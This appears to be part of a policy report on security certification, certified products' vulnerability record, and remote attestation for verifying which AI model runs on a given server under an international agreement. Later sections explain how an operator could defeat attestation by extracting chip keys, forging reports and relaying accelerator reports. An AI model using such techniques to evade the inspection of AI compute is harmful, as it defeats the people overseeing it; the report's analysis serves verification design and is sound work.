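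The move to quantum-resistant algorithms adds to the certification work. A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that most gateways use to agree on keys and check signatures, and an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it later. In August 2024 NIST published three replacement standards, one for agreeing on keys (ML-KEM) and two for signatures (ML-DSA and SLH-DSA). In its 2022 timetable for national security systems, the NSA wanted network equipment to prefer quantum-resistant methods by 2026 and use only those methods by 2030. Adding the new algorithms changes the module, so the maker needs a new or updated validation. Until that is granted, the maker can sell either the validated gateway with the old algorithms or an unvalidated one with the new algorithms, which government buyers may not be allowed to use.

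### The maker pays the laboratory

The company that wants the certificate chooses the laboratory and pays it. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria set out the consequences in 2009, and Patel builds on their argument. Buyers see only the word "certified" and cannot tell a thorough evaluation from a lenient one. A maker therefore has little reason to pay for a thorough evaluation, and a laboratory known for finding problems may lose customers to a more lenient one. If the laboratory misses a flaw, the losses fall on the buyers, who had no say in choosing it.

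Vulnerability analysis is the activity most exposed to this pressure. A scheme can require the evaluator to offer each encryption method in turn, but it cannot ensure that they find an unknown flaw. How far the evaluator goes depends on skill, curiosity and the days left in the budget. Patel gives the example of a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated with a paperclip, an attack nobody in the evaluation had thought to try.

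Schemes have several defences: they accredit laboratories and can withdraw the accreditation, they review every evaluation technical report, and they publish detailed tests that leave less to the laboratory's judgement. Exact conformance stops makers from choosing the requirements their own products are evaluated against. Governments also check one another's schemes. The CCRA Management Committee (2006), which runs the main international agreement on certificates, decided to exclude purely commercial certification bodies on the grounds that recognition depends on trust between government organisations.

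Europe has since moved the other way by letting private companies issue certificates under its new scheme, EUCC. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has reported one from a private body in Spain, and atsec says that its certification arm has approved two of atsec's own laboratories to work with it. *Current certifications*, a list of products certified by the Swedish company Combitech, includes a level 4 information exchange gateway, a device that controls what passes between networks. Saab developed the gateway and sponsored its evaluation, and Combitech, long a Saab subsidiary, tested it in its own laboratory and certified it. Accreditation rules require such firms to keep the roles apart and to manage conflicts of interest, and nothing in the list suggests that the work was done improperly. But a foreign government deciding whether to rely on the gateway would find that its maker, tester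 and certifier belong to the same corporate group.

Two rival states have a further problem, because government certifiers are not neutral either. The Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA* gives NIAP's address as Fort Meade, Maryland, the headquarters of the NSA, which runs NIAP. Canada's scheme belongs to its signals intelligence agency, and Spain's to a centre within its national intelligence service. These agencies have the code-breakers best able to spot a weak design, but they also have an interest in other countries using weak designs. Crypto AG, for example, sold foreign governments cipher machines that US and West German intelligence had secretly weakened.

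### The recognition arrangement

Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accept one another's certificates, so a maker does not have to repeat the process in each member country. Of the 36 members, 18 "authorizing" members both issue and accept certificates, including the United States, Germany, France, Japan, South Korea and India. The other 18 only accept them. This second group now includes the United Kingdom, a founder that used to issue certificates. Cyprus joined the group in July 2025, according to its Digital Security Authority.

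China and Russia are not members, but some rival states are. India issues certificates, and Pakistan has agreed, at least on paper, to accept them. However, a member can decline to recognise a certificate if the product would protect classified information, and no member has to buy anything. Neither government therefore has to rely on the other for anything important.

Since 2014 the arrangement has also limited how much of an evaluation counts abroad. According to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* page, members recognise evaluations at levels 1 and 2. They recognise requirements above that, up to level 4, only in evaluations against a collaborative protection profile, which an international working group writes and the members endorse. If the gateway's maker obtains a level 4 certificate without such a profile, other members treat it as level 2. That excludes the source code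 sampling, the checks on the development site and the analysis that assumes a more capable attacker, which are the parts a distrustful buyer would value most.

Certificates also last for different periods. In the records behind sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a certificate issued in the United States on 1 June 2026 for a Juniper network switch lasts two years, while one issued the same day for a French identity-card application lasts five.

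### Europe's scheme and the AI Act

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets the rules for EUCC, the first scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. EUCC is voluntary and uses the Common Criteria. Its two grades, "substantial" and "high", depend on the strength of the attacker assumed in the vulnerability analysis and correspond roughly to Common Criteria evaluation assurance levels 1 to 3 and 4 to 7. Makers may not assess their own products. Evaluators can ask for source code where they need it, and a certificate normally lasts no more than five years.

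The maker must also promise that the products it sells under the certificate are strictly identical to the one examined. Crypto AG, which made secure and rigged versions of the same machine, would have broken that promise. But the certification body relies mostly on the maker's signature, because it doesn't routinely take apart the units that customers receive.

Makers could apply for EUCC certificates from 27 February 2025, according to the European Commission. At the start of March 2026, the national schemes in the EU had to stop issuing new certificates, which leaves EUCC as the only Common Criteria scheme with mutual recognition inside the Union. It is less settled how EUCC's privately issued certificates fit with the CCRA, which excluded commercial certifiers. atsec says it will keep working with the Swedish government's scheme as a licensed body, under rules for how the two systems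 coexist.

Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification* reports that EUCC was the only EU-wide scheme adopted since 2019, while schemes for cloud services, 5G and digital identity were stuck. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement for the Cybersecurity Act, under which new schemes should take 12 months by default. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Cybersecurity Act 2*, adds that businesses could use certificates to show that they comply with EU law, and that European certificates could gain international recognition on the principle of equivalence.

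The proposal had not become law by early December 2026, and most of the dispute is about suppliers. The Commission wanted the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks and then exclude companies they control from critical infrastructure. In May several member states asked whether the EU had any authority to do this, since national security is their responsibility, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). Around the end of November the member states dropped the country designations, reportedly for fear of Chinese retaliation, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*. Regulators would instead judge companies individually and could still exclude them.

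Certification doesn't settle this argument, because a maker can still send a malicious update to a Chinese or American gateway a week after a laboratory finds that it meets its security target. European telecoms, car, cloud and electricity associations came close to making this point in a joint letter that InfoCom's *Κλαδικοί φορείς ζητούν αξιολόγηση κινδύνου πριν από αποκλεισμούς προμηθευτών* (2026) reported on 1 December. They want exclusions based on a supplier's identity to apply only to components that the supplier can still reach, update or influence after installation. That would include the gateway and the accelerators' firmware, but not a passive part such as a cable. The associations also have money at stake, and they warn that limits on AI equipment would raise the cost of European data centres.

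The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems, including those that serve as safety components in electricity or water supply, to resist cyberattack. Under Article 42, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet this requirement to the extent that the certificate covers the requirement, provided the EU has published a reference to the scheme in its Official Journal. DIGITALEUROPE's *Cybersecurity Act review* (2026), an industry association's response to the proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act, welcomes the wider use of such presumptions.

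The link has little practical effect yet. The duties for this group of systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in May the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The first European standard that companies can use to show compliance with the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management, not cybersecurity.

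The Act's cybersecurity requirement also poses a technical problem, because it covers attacks on the model itself, such as poisoned training data or inputs designed to fool it. A Common Criteria evaluation checks a product against a list of claims, and Patel points out that a learned model has no such list. Its behaviour changes whenever its weights do, and researchers discover its typical failures by experiment. Nobody has settled what a requirement for a classifier should state or how a laboratory would test it. An EUCC certificate could therefore cover the gateway in front of an AI system well before it could cover the system itself.

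### Separate testing in the United States and China

The United States has begun to restrict who can own test laboratories. Those that work for NIAP must be US companies on US soil. In May 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, voted to stop recognising test laboratories that a foreign adversary such as China owns or controls, with a threshold of 10 percent ownership. That September it began proceedings against several Chinese laboratories. The FCC's tests mostly concern radio emissions, and the rule does not apply to the Common Criteria. It still affects many products, as the FCC estimated that about three quarters of the electronics sold in the United States went through laboratories in China.

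China has adopted the text of the Common Criteria as a national standard, GB/T 18336, but it evaluates products at home and publishes its own lists. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western researchers link to the Ministry of State Security, issued a list of "secure and reliable" products in December 2023. It named 18 processors, all from Chinese companies, along with operating systems and databases. Under official purchasing guidelines, government bodies were to favour such products. According to press reports at the time, the main criterion was how much of the design and production took place in China, and applicants had to hand over their complete development documents and code. That is deeper access than a US evaluation requires.

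A maker who wanted to sell the gateway to both the US and Chinese governments would need two evaluations, even though the two standards share most of their wording. The Chinese evaluation would probably expose the gateway's source code to evaluators with ties to an intelligence service, and US officials might then hesitate to buy the gateway.

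## The security record of certified products

The gateway's buyers need to know how well certified products resist attack, whichever country's laboratory examines it. The broadest evidence comes from *sec-certs*, a 2023 study in which Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic compared Common Criteria certificates with public records of security flaws.

### Certificates matched to known flaws

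The researchers collected the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates. Their program looked for each product in the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly reported flaws and the products they affect. It accepted a match only if the maker was the same, the version numbers agreed and the product names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 matched certificates by hand and found that 89 percent of the matches were right.

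The program found known flaws in about 5 percent of the active certificates (88) and 7 percent of the archived ones (274). The true numbers are probably higher, because many flaws never get a database entry and the program could match only 684 products, 13 percent of the total, to anything in the database. More than half of those 684 had a flaw, but that rate probably doesn't apply to the rest, because a product often enters the database only when somebody reports a flaw in it. Some wrong matches inflate the counts, and so does the inclusion of flaws in parts of a product that the evaluation left out. The researchers argue that those flaws should count because buyers expect a certificate to cover the whole product.

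About 41 percent of the flaws were public before the product received its certificate. The maker may have patched some of them in the certified version, and others may lie outside the evaluation boundary, but the published documents rarely show which explanation applies. The researchers also read 25 updates to certificates. One update, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were public before the product was certified. In several others, flaws were dismissed as out of scope and the reasons were given in a confidential report.

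To see whether deeper evaluation helped, the researchers calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Assurance level had a correlation of −0.28 with the average severity of a product's flaws and −0.02, indistinguishable from zero, with the number of flaws. Products with higher levels therefore tended to have less severe flaws, but about as many of them. The researchers call the relationship with severity strong, which seems generous because it accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in rank. The severity correlation also rests only on products with at least one known flaw, a few hundred at most.

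Even a much stronger correlation would not show that evaluation made the products safer. Makers choose which level to apply for, and a company that already designs carefully can reach a high level more cheaply. Products certified at high levels also tend to be small and to have fewer features that an attacker can reach over a network, which lowers their severity scores whatever the laboratory does. Researchers may also spend less time attacking expensive, specialised equipment. Separating these explanations would require comparing certified products with similar uncertified ones, which the study does not do.

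The correlations leave out smartcards, which make up about a third of all certificates and most of those at high levels. Card makers rarely use the database to report flaws, and the program found only two smartcard flaws in it, affecting 23 certificates.

The figures are from 2023. By 2024 the collection had grown to 5,780 certificates (Matyas 2024, *Enhancing Transparency*). In April 2026 the project's website, sec-certs, listed a journal version of the study and a paper on how certified products depend on one another, but no newer count of flaws.

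### ROCA: weak keys from certified chips

One of the two smartcard flaws in the database was ROCA, a weakness in RSA keys made by chips from the German company Infineon. An RSA key pair is made from two large secret prime numbers, p and q. The public key contains their product, N, and the pair is secure only as long as nobody can work out p and q from N.

Finding large primes takes a smartcard a long time, so Infineon used a shortcut called Fast Prime, which tried only candidates that were not divisible by small primes. Each candidate left the same remainder as some power of 65,537 when divided by L, the product of all primes up to 701. The shortcut avoided many wasted tests, but the powers of a single number cover only a tiny fraction of the possible remainders.

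The pattern is visible even when N is divided by a number as small as 11. With a sound generator, each remainder from 1 to 10 occurs equally often, but with a Fast Prime key the remainder is always 1 or 10.

The attack uses a known algorithm that finds p quickly from its remainder on division by some number v, provided v is at least a quarter as long as N, or 512 bits for a 2048-bit key. L is about 970 bits long, so the attacker can use a smaller divisor of L, chosen so that the powers of 65,537 leave relatively few different remainders, and try each one. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), who discovered the flaw, estimated in *ROCA* that breaking a 2048-bit key would take at most 141 processor-years, or about $40,000 of rented computing. Breaking a 1024-bit key would cost at most $76. The attacker needs only the public key, not physical access to the card.

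The evaluation missed this flaw. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, Germany's certification body, the BSI, had certified the function, and nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification. Some of the affected chips had certificates above level 5. Yet a laboratory could have found the problem by generating 20 keys and dividing each by 11. The flawed function's keys always leave a remainder of 1 or 10, but a sound generator would produce 20 such keys in a row only about once in 100 trillion trials. In 2013, Bernstein et al. had already factored 184 keys from Taiwanese government smartcards whose manufacturer advertised that they had passed stringent certification.

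Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, ask whether the BSI ever required Infineon to justify its method. They also quote the discoverers' complaint that the scoring rewards secrecy, because evaluators treat a product as harder to attack if its design is hard for outsiders to obtain. Secrecy did not protect the keys for long once the flaw was announced. Working part-time from the limited details the discoverers had released, Bernstein and Lange figured out the main ideas in a day and had a working attack within a week.

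The flaw spread because makers build certified products on top of other certified products. The Masaryk program linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found another 119 that referred to them. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues found that 77 other certified products depended, directly or indirectly, on a single vulnerable Infineon chip. Components that many products depended on also tended to have higher assurance levels, so the most trusted components are often the ones whose failure would do the most damage.

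Estonia had about 800,000 affected identity cards, in a country of 1.3 million people. The researchers who discovered the vulnerability told Infineon in February 2017. In June an Austrian notice to all EU members named two vulnerable products, both from another company that used Infineon's chips. Estonia's cards contained a different certified chip with the same library, so following the references from the named products would not have led to them. Estonia's government learned of the problem only around the start of September, shortly before local elections with online voting. RIA, the state agency responsible for the system, wrote in *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) that the notification channels and the vendors failed, and that the researchers provided the information.

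In early November Estonia suspended the digital credentials on 760,000 cards. A month later people had updated about 330,000 cards, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). The cards could be updated because they also held other cryptographic code. Without it, Estonia would have had to replace far more of them.

### EUCLEAK and earlier timing leaks

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic code, this time in elliptic-curve signatures. To sign a message with hash h, the chip picks a fresh secret number k, derives a public value r from it, and uses its private key d to compute

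s = (h + r·d) / k

with all arithmetic modulo a fixed public number. Anyone can see h, r and s. An attacker who learns k for just one signature can therefore calculate the private key as d = (s·k − h) / r. Infineon's code took a slightly different time to compute 1/k for different values of k, and Roche measured the difference by recording the chip's electromagnetic radiation with a probe. The attack worked on a YubiKey, a small device that people use to log in to websites.

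NinjaLab, Roche's company, says that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 evaluations. The evaluators missed it even though the vulnerable code was inside the boundary. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024) quotes a passage, apparently from NinjaLab, saying that these evaluations covered the code and assumed an attacker of moderate or high ability. One of the cards Roche studied received a level 5 certificate in 2018, the year after ROCA became public. Its cryptographic library had the same version number as the one with the ROCA flaw.

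heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* gives the attack's official severity score as 4.9 out of 10. The attacker needs the device in hand and may also need the owner's password or PIN. That score is reasonable for a security key on someone's keyring, but it would be too low for a chip that signs evidence for foreign inspectors, because the operator would keep the chip in its own building for years and have a motive to copy the signing key.

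Two earlier attacks, TPM-Fail and Minerva, also recovered keys from small differences in signing time. TPM-Fail affected a certified security chip from STMicroelectronics, whose evaluation apparently missed the leak. Minerva affected a certified smartcard built on a separately evaluated cryptographic toolbox. The toolbox's documents described both secure functions and faster ones without protection against this kind of leak, and the card probably used the faster ones by mistake. The toolbox's evaluation had excluded the faster functions from its security claims, and the card's evaluation probably missed that the card relied on them.

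### The paperclip and the camera

Payment terminals contain sensors meant to erase their secrets if somebody opens them. In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University bypassed the sensors on a Visa-approved model. Patel describes the attack as cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal communication line. That line carried the customer's PIN and account details, unencrypted, between the terminal and the bank card. A criminal could use them to make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card and withdraw money from cash machines that still accepted such copies.

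The evaluation missed the attack, even though tamper resistance was a main reason for testing the terminal. Those who relied on the terminal couldn't see the certification report, so they couldn't tell which attacks the laboratory had tried.

One example of exclusion is a network camera certified in Norway, whose certification report assumes that attackers cannot connect a malicious device to the camera's local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network interface, which is the obvious way to attack the camera. *Chain of trust* also describes makers who responded to a newly found flaw by narrowing the scope of the certificate and leaving the flaw in place. That can be reasonable for a component that nobody can update, but the buyer has to compare the old and new documents to notice the change.

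### Britain's examination of Huawei

Britain examined one supplier, the Chinese company Huawei, much more deeply. From 2010, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury reviewed the company's telecoms equipment before and during its use in British networks. Huawei funded the centre, but its staff had British security clearance and could read Huawei's source code. A board led by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later oversaw the work.

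In its 2019 report, the oversight board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks from Huawei's equipment. One reason was that the examiners read source code, but the networks ran binaries, the machine code a compiler produces from it. An examiner can check that the two correspond by compiling the source independently and comparing the result bit by bit with the file the supplier ships. This works only if the supplier records its tools, settings and component versions and uses the same ones each time. Huawei's build process did not meet these conditions. Some of its tools were obsolete, and some produced different output from the same input. Until the company fixed this, the board could not be confident that the code its experts had read was the code running in British networks.

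The centre also found many ordinary faults. One release of the software for a mobile base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. A programmer could easily fix a flaw in one copy and leave it in the others. The National Cyber Security Centre did not attribute the defects to Chinese state interference.

These examiners had more time and access than almost any certification laboratory. They found the main problem and reported it year after year, but Huawei was slow to correct it. In July 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It cited new US sanctions, which would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers and make the equipment even harder to assess. For a verifier, the difficulty with binaries may matter more than the faults, because a rival state could hand over clean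 source code and install something else.

### AI and the life of a certificate

A certificate can last five years, and for much of that time the scarcity of people able to find new flaws has protected it. Infineon's signature code lasted 14 years before anyone published an attack. AI models now do some of the work of finding flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in every major operating system. One, in OpenBSD, a system known for its careful security reviews, was 27 years old. Another, in FreeBSD, was 17 years old and let an attacker take over a machine across a network. Certified products often include code from such systems. The software on Juniper's switches, for example, derives from FreeBSD, though it does not necessarily contain this flaw.

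More discoveries also make it harder to keep a product both patched and certified. If researchers publish a serious flaw in the gateway every few weeks, an operator who installs each patch will run an uncertified version most of the time.

AI can also find weaknesses in the algorithms themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the key strength in bits, a large loss because each bit doubles the attacker's work. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

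RAND's OC3 attackers, such as criminal syndicates, could afford this sum. Certification offers little protection against such an attack, because laboratories check that a product computes an approved algorithm correctly but assume that the algorithm is strong. If someone found a similar attack on a standard already in use, the certificates of every product that relied on that standard would stay formally valid until the certification schemes acted.

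Progress in factoring is less urgent. In September 2026 PostQuantum.com reported that RSA-896, an 896-bit number, had been factored with Claude, 16 days after the 862-bit RSA-260. The 829-bit RSA-250 was factored in 2020. With the number field sieve, the usual method for such records, a 2048-bit key would still take roughly 30 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one. Sound 2048-bit keys are therefore safe unless the method improves greatly, whereas Fast Prime keys of that length could already be broken in 2017 for the price of a car.

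Laboratories can use the same models. A model asked to look for patterns in Infineon's keys could probably have run the remainder test in minutes. If analysis took less work, a certification scheme could also re-examine products every month, though it would then need a way to suspend or amend certificates just as quickly.

### Basic faults and documentation

Defenders of certification can answer that it is valuable because it removes basic faults and forces manufacturers to document their products, and that it was never meant to stop a brilliant cryptanalyst.

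The evidence that certification removes basic faults is weak. In the Masaryk data, the most common weakness was the buffer overflow, a basic programming error in which software writes past the end of its allotted memory, followed by failure to check input. The eight most common weaknesses in an earlier study of open-source projects were all among the fifteen most common in certified products. This comparison covers kinds of flaw, not the number per product, so certified products may still have fewer flaws. Patel thinks that a laboratory with an accurate list of a product's components reliably catches the known flaws in them, which would be useful even if it caught nothing else. But makers are not required to list every component, and a laboratory cannot search for flaws in a library it does not know is there.

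The case for documentation is stronger. Of the requirements that Janovsky and colleagues tested, those for configuration management, which means tracking exactly which parts and versions make up a product, had the strongest negative correlation with the severity of flaws (−0.35). Huawei's build process lacked this discipline. The correlation has the same weaknesses as the one for assurance levels, but it also has a plausible mechanism, since a maker who knows where a faulty component is can replace it.

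Certification documents also help people trace a flaw after it is discovered. Researchers worked out the likely cause of Minerva from the toolbox's security target. In 2021 another team showed how to extract keys from Google's Titan security key, then spent between half a day and a day searching certification records for similar products. The Masaryk tool took 15 minutes and found 15 more certificates that referred to the vulnerable library. Google's chip was hard to study directly, so to plan the attack the team had used public certification reports to find smartcards with similar chips that they could buy and program themselves.

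## How a machine proves what it is running

A certificate doesn't show whether a particular machine still runs the certified version, but remote attestation can give a verifier in another country evidence of what the machine is running. The machine signs a description of itself with a key that the manufacturer put inside the chip, and anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature.

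The technique mainly serves cloud customers, who run programs on other companies' machines. Server processors from Intel and AMD can create a trusted execution environment, an area meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operating system and owner. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. All three encrypt the protected memory with keys that the server's software never holds. This is called confidential computing. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, the design guarantees confidentiality, integrity and attestation but not availability, so the operator can still switch a machine off.

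### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Details differ between manufacturers, but the process generally has six steps.

1. The manufacturer fixes a secret in each chip at the factory, and the chip derives a signing key from it.
2. The manufacturer issues a key certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to one of its genuine chips. No laboratory takes part, so this is a different thing from a Common Criteria certificate.
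3. When the protected area starts, the processor hashes the code and settings that it loads. If m is the running total and c is the next component, the new total is hash(m, hash(c)). The final total, called the measurement, changes if anybody alters, adds or reorders a component.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip puts the measurement, its identifier, its firmware version and the nonce into a report and signs it.
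6. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's key certificates, checks the nonce, and compares the measurement with a list of expected values.

Without the nonce, an operator could record one good report and send it again every day while running something else. The verifier also has to check that the report comes from the machine it is connected to, which *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) treats as a separate requirement. To link the report to the connection, the protected program commonly puts the key for its encrypted connection into a free field of the report before the chip signs it.

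| Step | Whom or what the verifier relies on | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Secret in the chip | The manufacturer and its factory | Someone keeps a copy and signs false reports |
| Key certificate | The manufacturer | It certifies a key that is not in any chip |
| Measurement | The chip's built-in start-up code and firmware | They record approved software but load something else |
| Nonce | The verifier's own random number generator | The operator predicts the number and prepares a report in advance |
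| Signed report | The chip's ability to keep its key secret | Someone with access to the machine extracts the key |
| Comparison | Whoever compiles the list of expected values | The list includes harmful software, or is out of date |

Rival states would worry most about the manufacturer. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that the manufacturer knows either the signing key or the secret from which the chip derives it. A government that can compel the manufacturer could therefore obtain a false report that appears to come from any of the manufacturer's chips.

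### Adding the accelerators

The main processor's protected memory does not cover the accelerators, which do most of the AI work. Nvidia extended the scheme to its accelerators, which are graphics processing units (GPUs), first with the H100 and then with Blackwell. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how a GPU identifies itself. Nvidia fuses an identity key into each GPU, and a chain of five key certificates links the GPU to Nvidia's root key. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs its reports.

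The verifier then needs two reports, one from the main processor covering the virtual machine and one from the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after the attestation checks succeed. The hardware encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs in the same system. *πCreds* (2026) reports that most language models slow down very little in this mode.

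The verifier now relies on Nvidia as well as Intel or AMD. It also relies on the link between the two reports, because a genuine GPU report is of little use if the GPU is in a different computer.

Cloud companies sell most of the components a machine needs to prove what it is running, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google's and Amazon's main AI services did not let a customer check which model had produced an answer. Some smaller providers, such as Tinfoil and NEAR AI Cloud, run models in protected environments, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *Beyond Training* estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement for such checks within two to three years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious about regulatory and treaty use, and concludes that attesting workloads on AI accelerators still needs research. The second assessment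 seems to fit rival states better, since they lack a regulator's power to inspect a domestic company and fine it for cheating.

### A named model on a named machine

Suppose the imagined data centre has 2,500 servers with eight accelerators each. The inspectors want to know whether the server in rack 14 is running the model that passed the agreed safety tests or a more capable, untested one. During the tests, both governments recorded the SHA-256 hash of the model's weights, which identifies the file without revealing it. On a site visit, the inspectors recorded the identifiers of the server's processor and accelerators.

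The weights load after the protected area has started, so the measurement does not cover them. The two governments therefore agree on a small loading program, whose source code both have read and compiled. The check then works as follows:

1. The loader reads the two terabytes of weights into protected memory and hashes them. At two gigabytes a second this takes about 17 minutes, so it does this once and keeps the result.
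2. The inspectors send a nonce.
3. The loader passes the nonce to the eight accelerators and collects a signed report from each.
4. The loader hashes together the nonce, the hash of the weights, the accelerators' reports and the key for its connection to the inspectors. It puts the result in the free field of the processor's report.
5. The processor adds the measurement of the loader and its own identifier, signs the report and sends it with the accelerators' reports.
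6. The inspectors check all nine signatures and identifiers, compare the measurement with that of the agreed loader, and recompute the value in the free field from the weights hash they recorded during the tests.

If the operator had loaded a different model, or changed even one weight, the value in the free field would not match. If everything matches, the inspectors have good evidence that the agreed loader read the tested weights on that server, but they learn nothing about the other 2,499 servers or any undeclared site. The loader must also block add-ons that change the model's behaviour, and the inspectors have to read its code to confirm that it does. The result depends above all on the signing key never having left the processor in rack 14.

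### The memory attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, two research groups published three attacks in which the attacker places a small device on the connection between a processor and its memory.

| Attack | Researchers | Equipment cost | Method | Systems broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Under €50 | Redirects memory addresses to read and alter data | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory |
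| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Under $1,000 | Reads encrypted traffic | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC | Under $1,000 | Reads encrypted traffic | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory, and through Intel's systems Nvidia's GPU attestation |

KU Leuven gives the cost of the Battering RAM device, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives the cost of WireTap. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of its own attack and notes that earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. The equipment now fits the $1,000 budget of RAND's OC1 attackers, although a typical OC1 attacker would lack the skill and the physical access.

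All three attacks exploit the same weakness in how the processor encrypts data on its way to memory. The encryption depends only on the key and the memory address, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program repeatedly stores either "approved" or "refused" at one address, an observer on the memory connection sees one of two ciphertexts each time. Once the observer learns which is which, they can read every later decision without the key. Intel (2026) describes this as a codebook in which each 16-byte block of memory has its own dictionary.

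A signing key leaks in a similar way. As the protected program computes a signature, it looks up stored values that depend on successive pieces of the key. Chuang and colleagues recognised each value from its ciphertext and recovered one of Intel's attestation keys from a single signing operation.

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness because its encryption changed with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. The server version protects up to a terabyte. To reach that size at an acceptable speed, Intel dropped the changing encryption and the checks that detected altered or outdated data.

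### Why one stolen key is enough

On Intel's systems, a program signed by Intel uses a processor-specific certification key to sign attestation keys, which in turn sign the reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted a certification key from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign any report they chose, on any computer, without running a protected environment.

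An attacker who reads one server's memory normally gets only the data on that server, but one who steals a certification key can impersonate genuine Intel hardware as often as they like. A verifier who accepts any genuine Intel processor cannot tell the fake machines from real ones. The key could come from a server that the attacker bought second-hand. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation while running the work without protection, by presenting the report of a GPU in another computer as their own. Nvidia's keys remained secret, but the forged processor report let the researchers attach the GPU's report to the wrong machine.

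A verifier can reduce the damage by accepting reports only from named processors. Sakurai explains that the manufacturer's key certificate ties each key to the identifier of one chip, so a key from one processor cannot pass for another's. This protects cloud customers better, because a thief would have to get into the provider's building and reach the right server.

It does not help the inspectors, since the processor in rack 14 is already in the operator's building. The operator could extract the processor's key, run an untested model, and have another computer answer each challenge with the correct identifier, measurement and weights hash. The eight accelerators would also have to produce valid reports, but they could keep doing so while other GPUs ran the untested model, which doesn't need Nvidia's protected mode. Every check in the example would pass. If the inspectors later discovered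 the theft, they would also have to doubt the server's earlier reports, because they could not tell when the operator took the key.

In some systems, one compromised server can expose the whole network. All the servers participating in Secret Network, a blockchain worth about $57 million at the time, shared one master key, which the researchers could obtain by extracting a key from a single server.

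### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD say that these attacks are outside their threat models, the lists of attackers that their products should resist. Intel did not plan to enter WireTap or Battering RAM in the public database of vulnerabilities, and pointed to a 2021 paper where it had stated the limits of its memory encryption. Intel kept that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

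This is a reasonable position towards a cloud customer, who fears hackers, other customers on the same server and perhaps a dishonest administrator working remotely. The provider guards the building and would risk its whole business by tampering with the servers. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. An intruder would therefore need more than access to the hardware.

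Under a treaty, the suspected company also guards the building and controls the operating system. The locks that reassure a cloud customer make it harder for inspectors to discover tampering by that company.

Some blockchain networks already have this problem, because anyone may join with their own server if it passes attestation. BuilderNet, a system for assembling blocks of Ethereum transactions, handles millions of dollars a month and relies on TDX to prevent its operators from cheating. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection.

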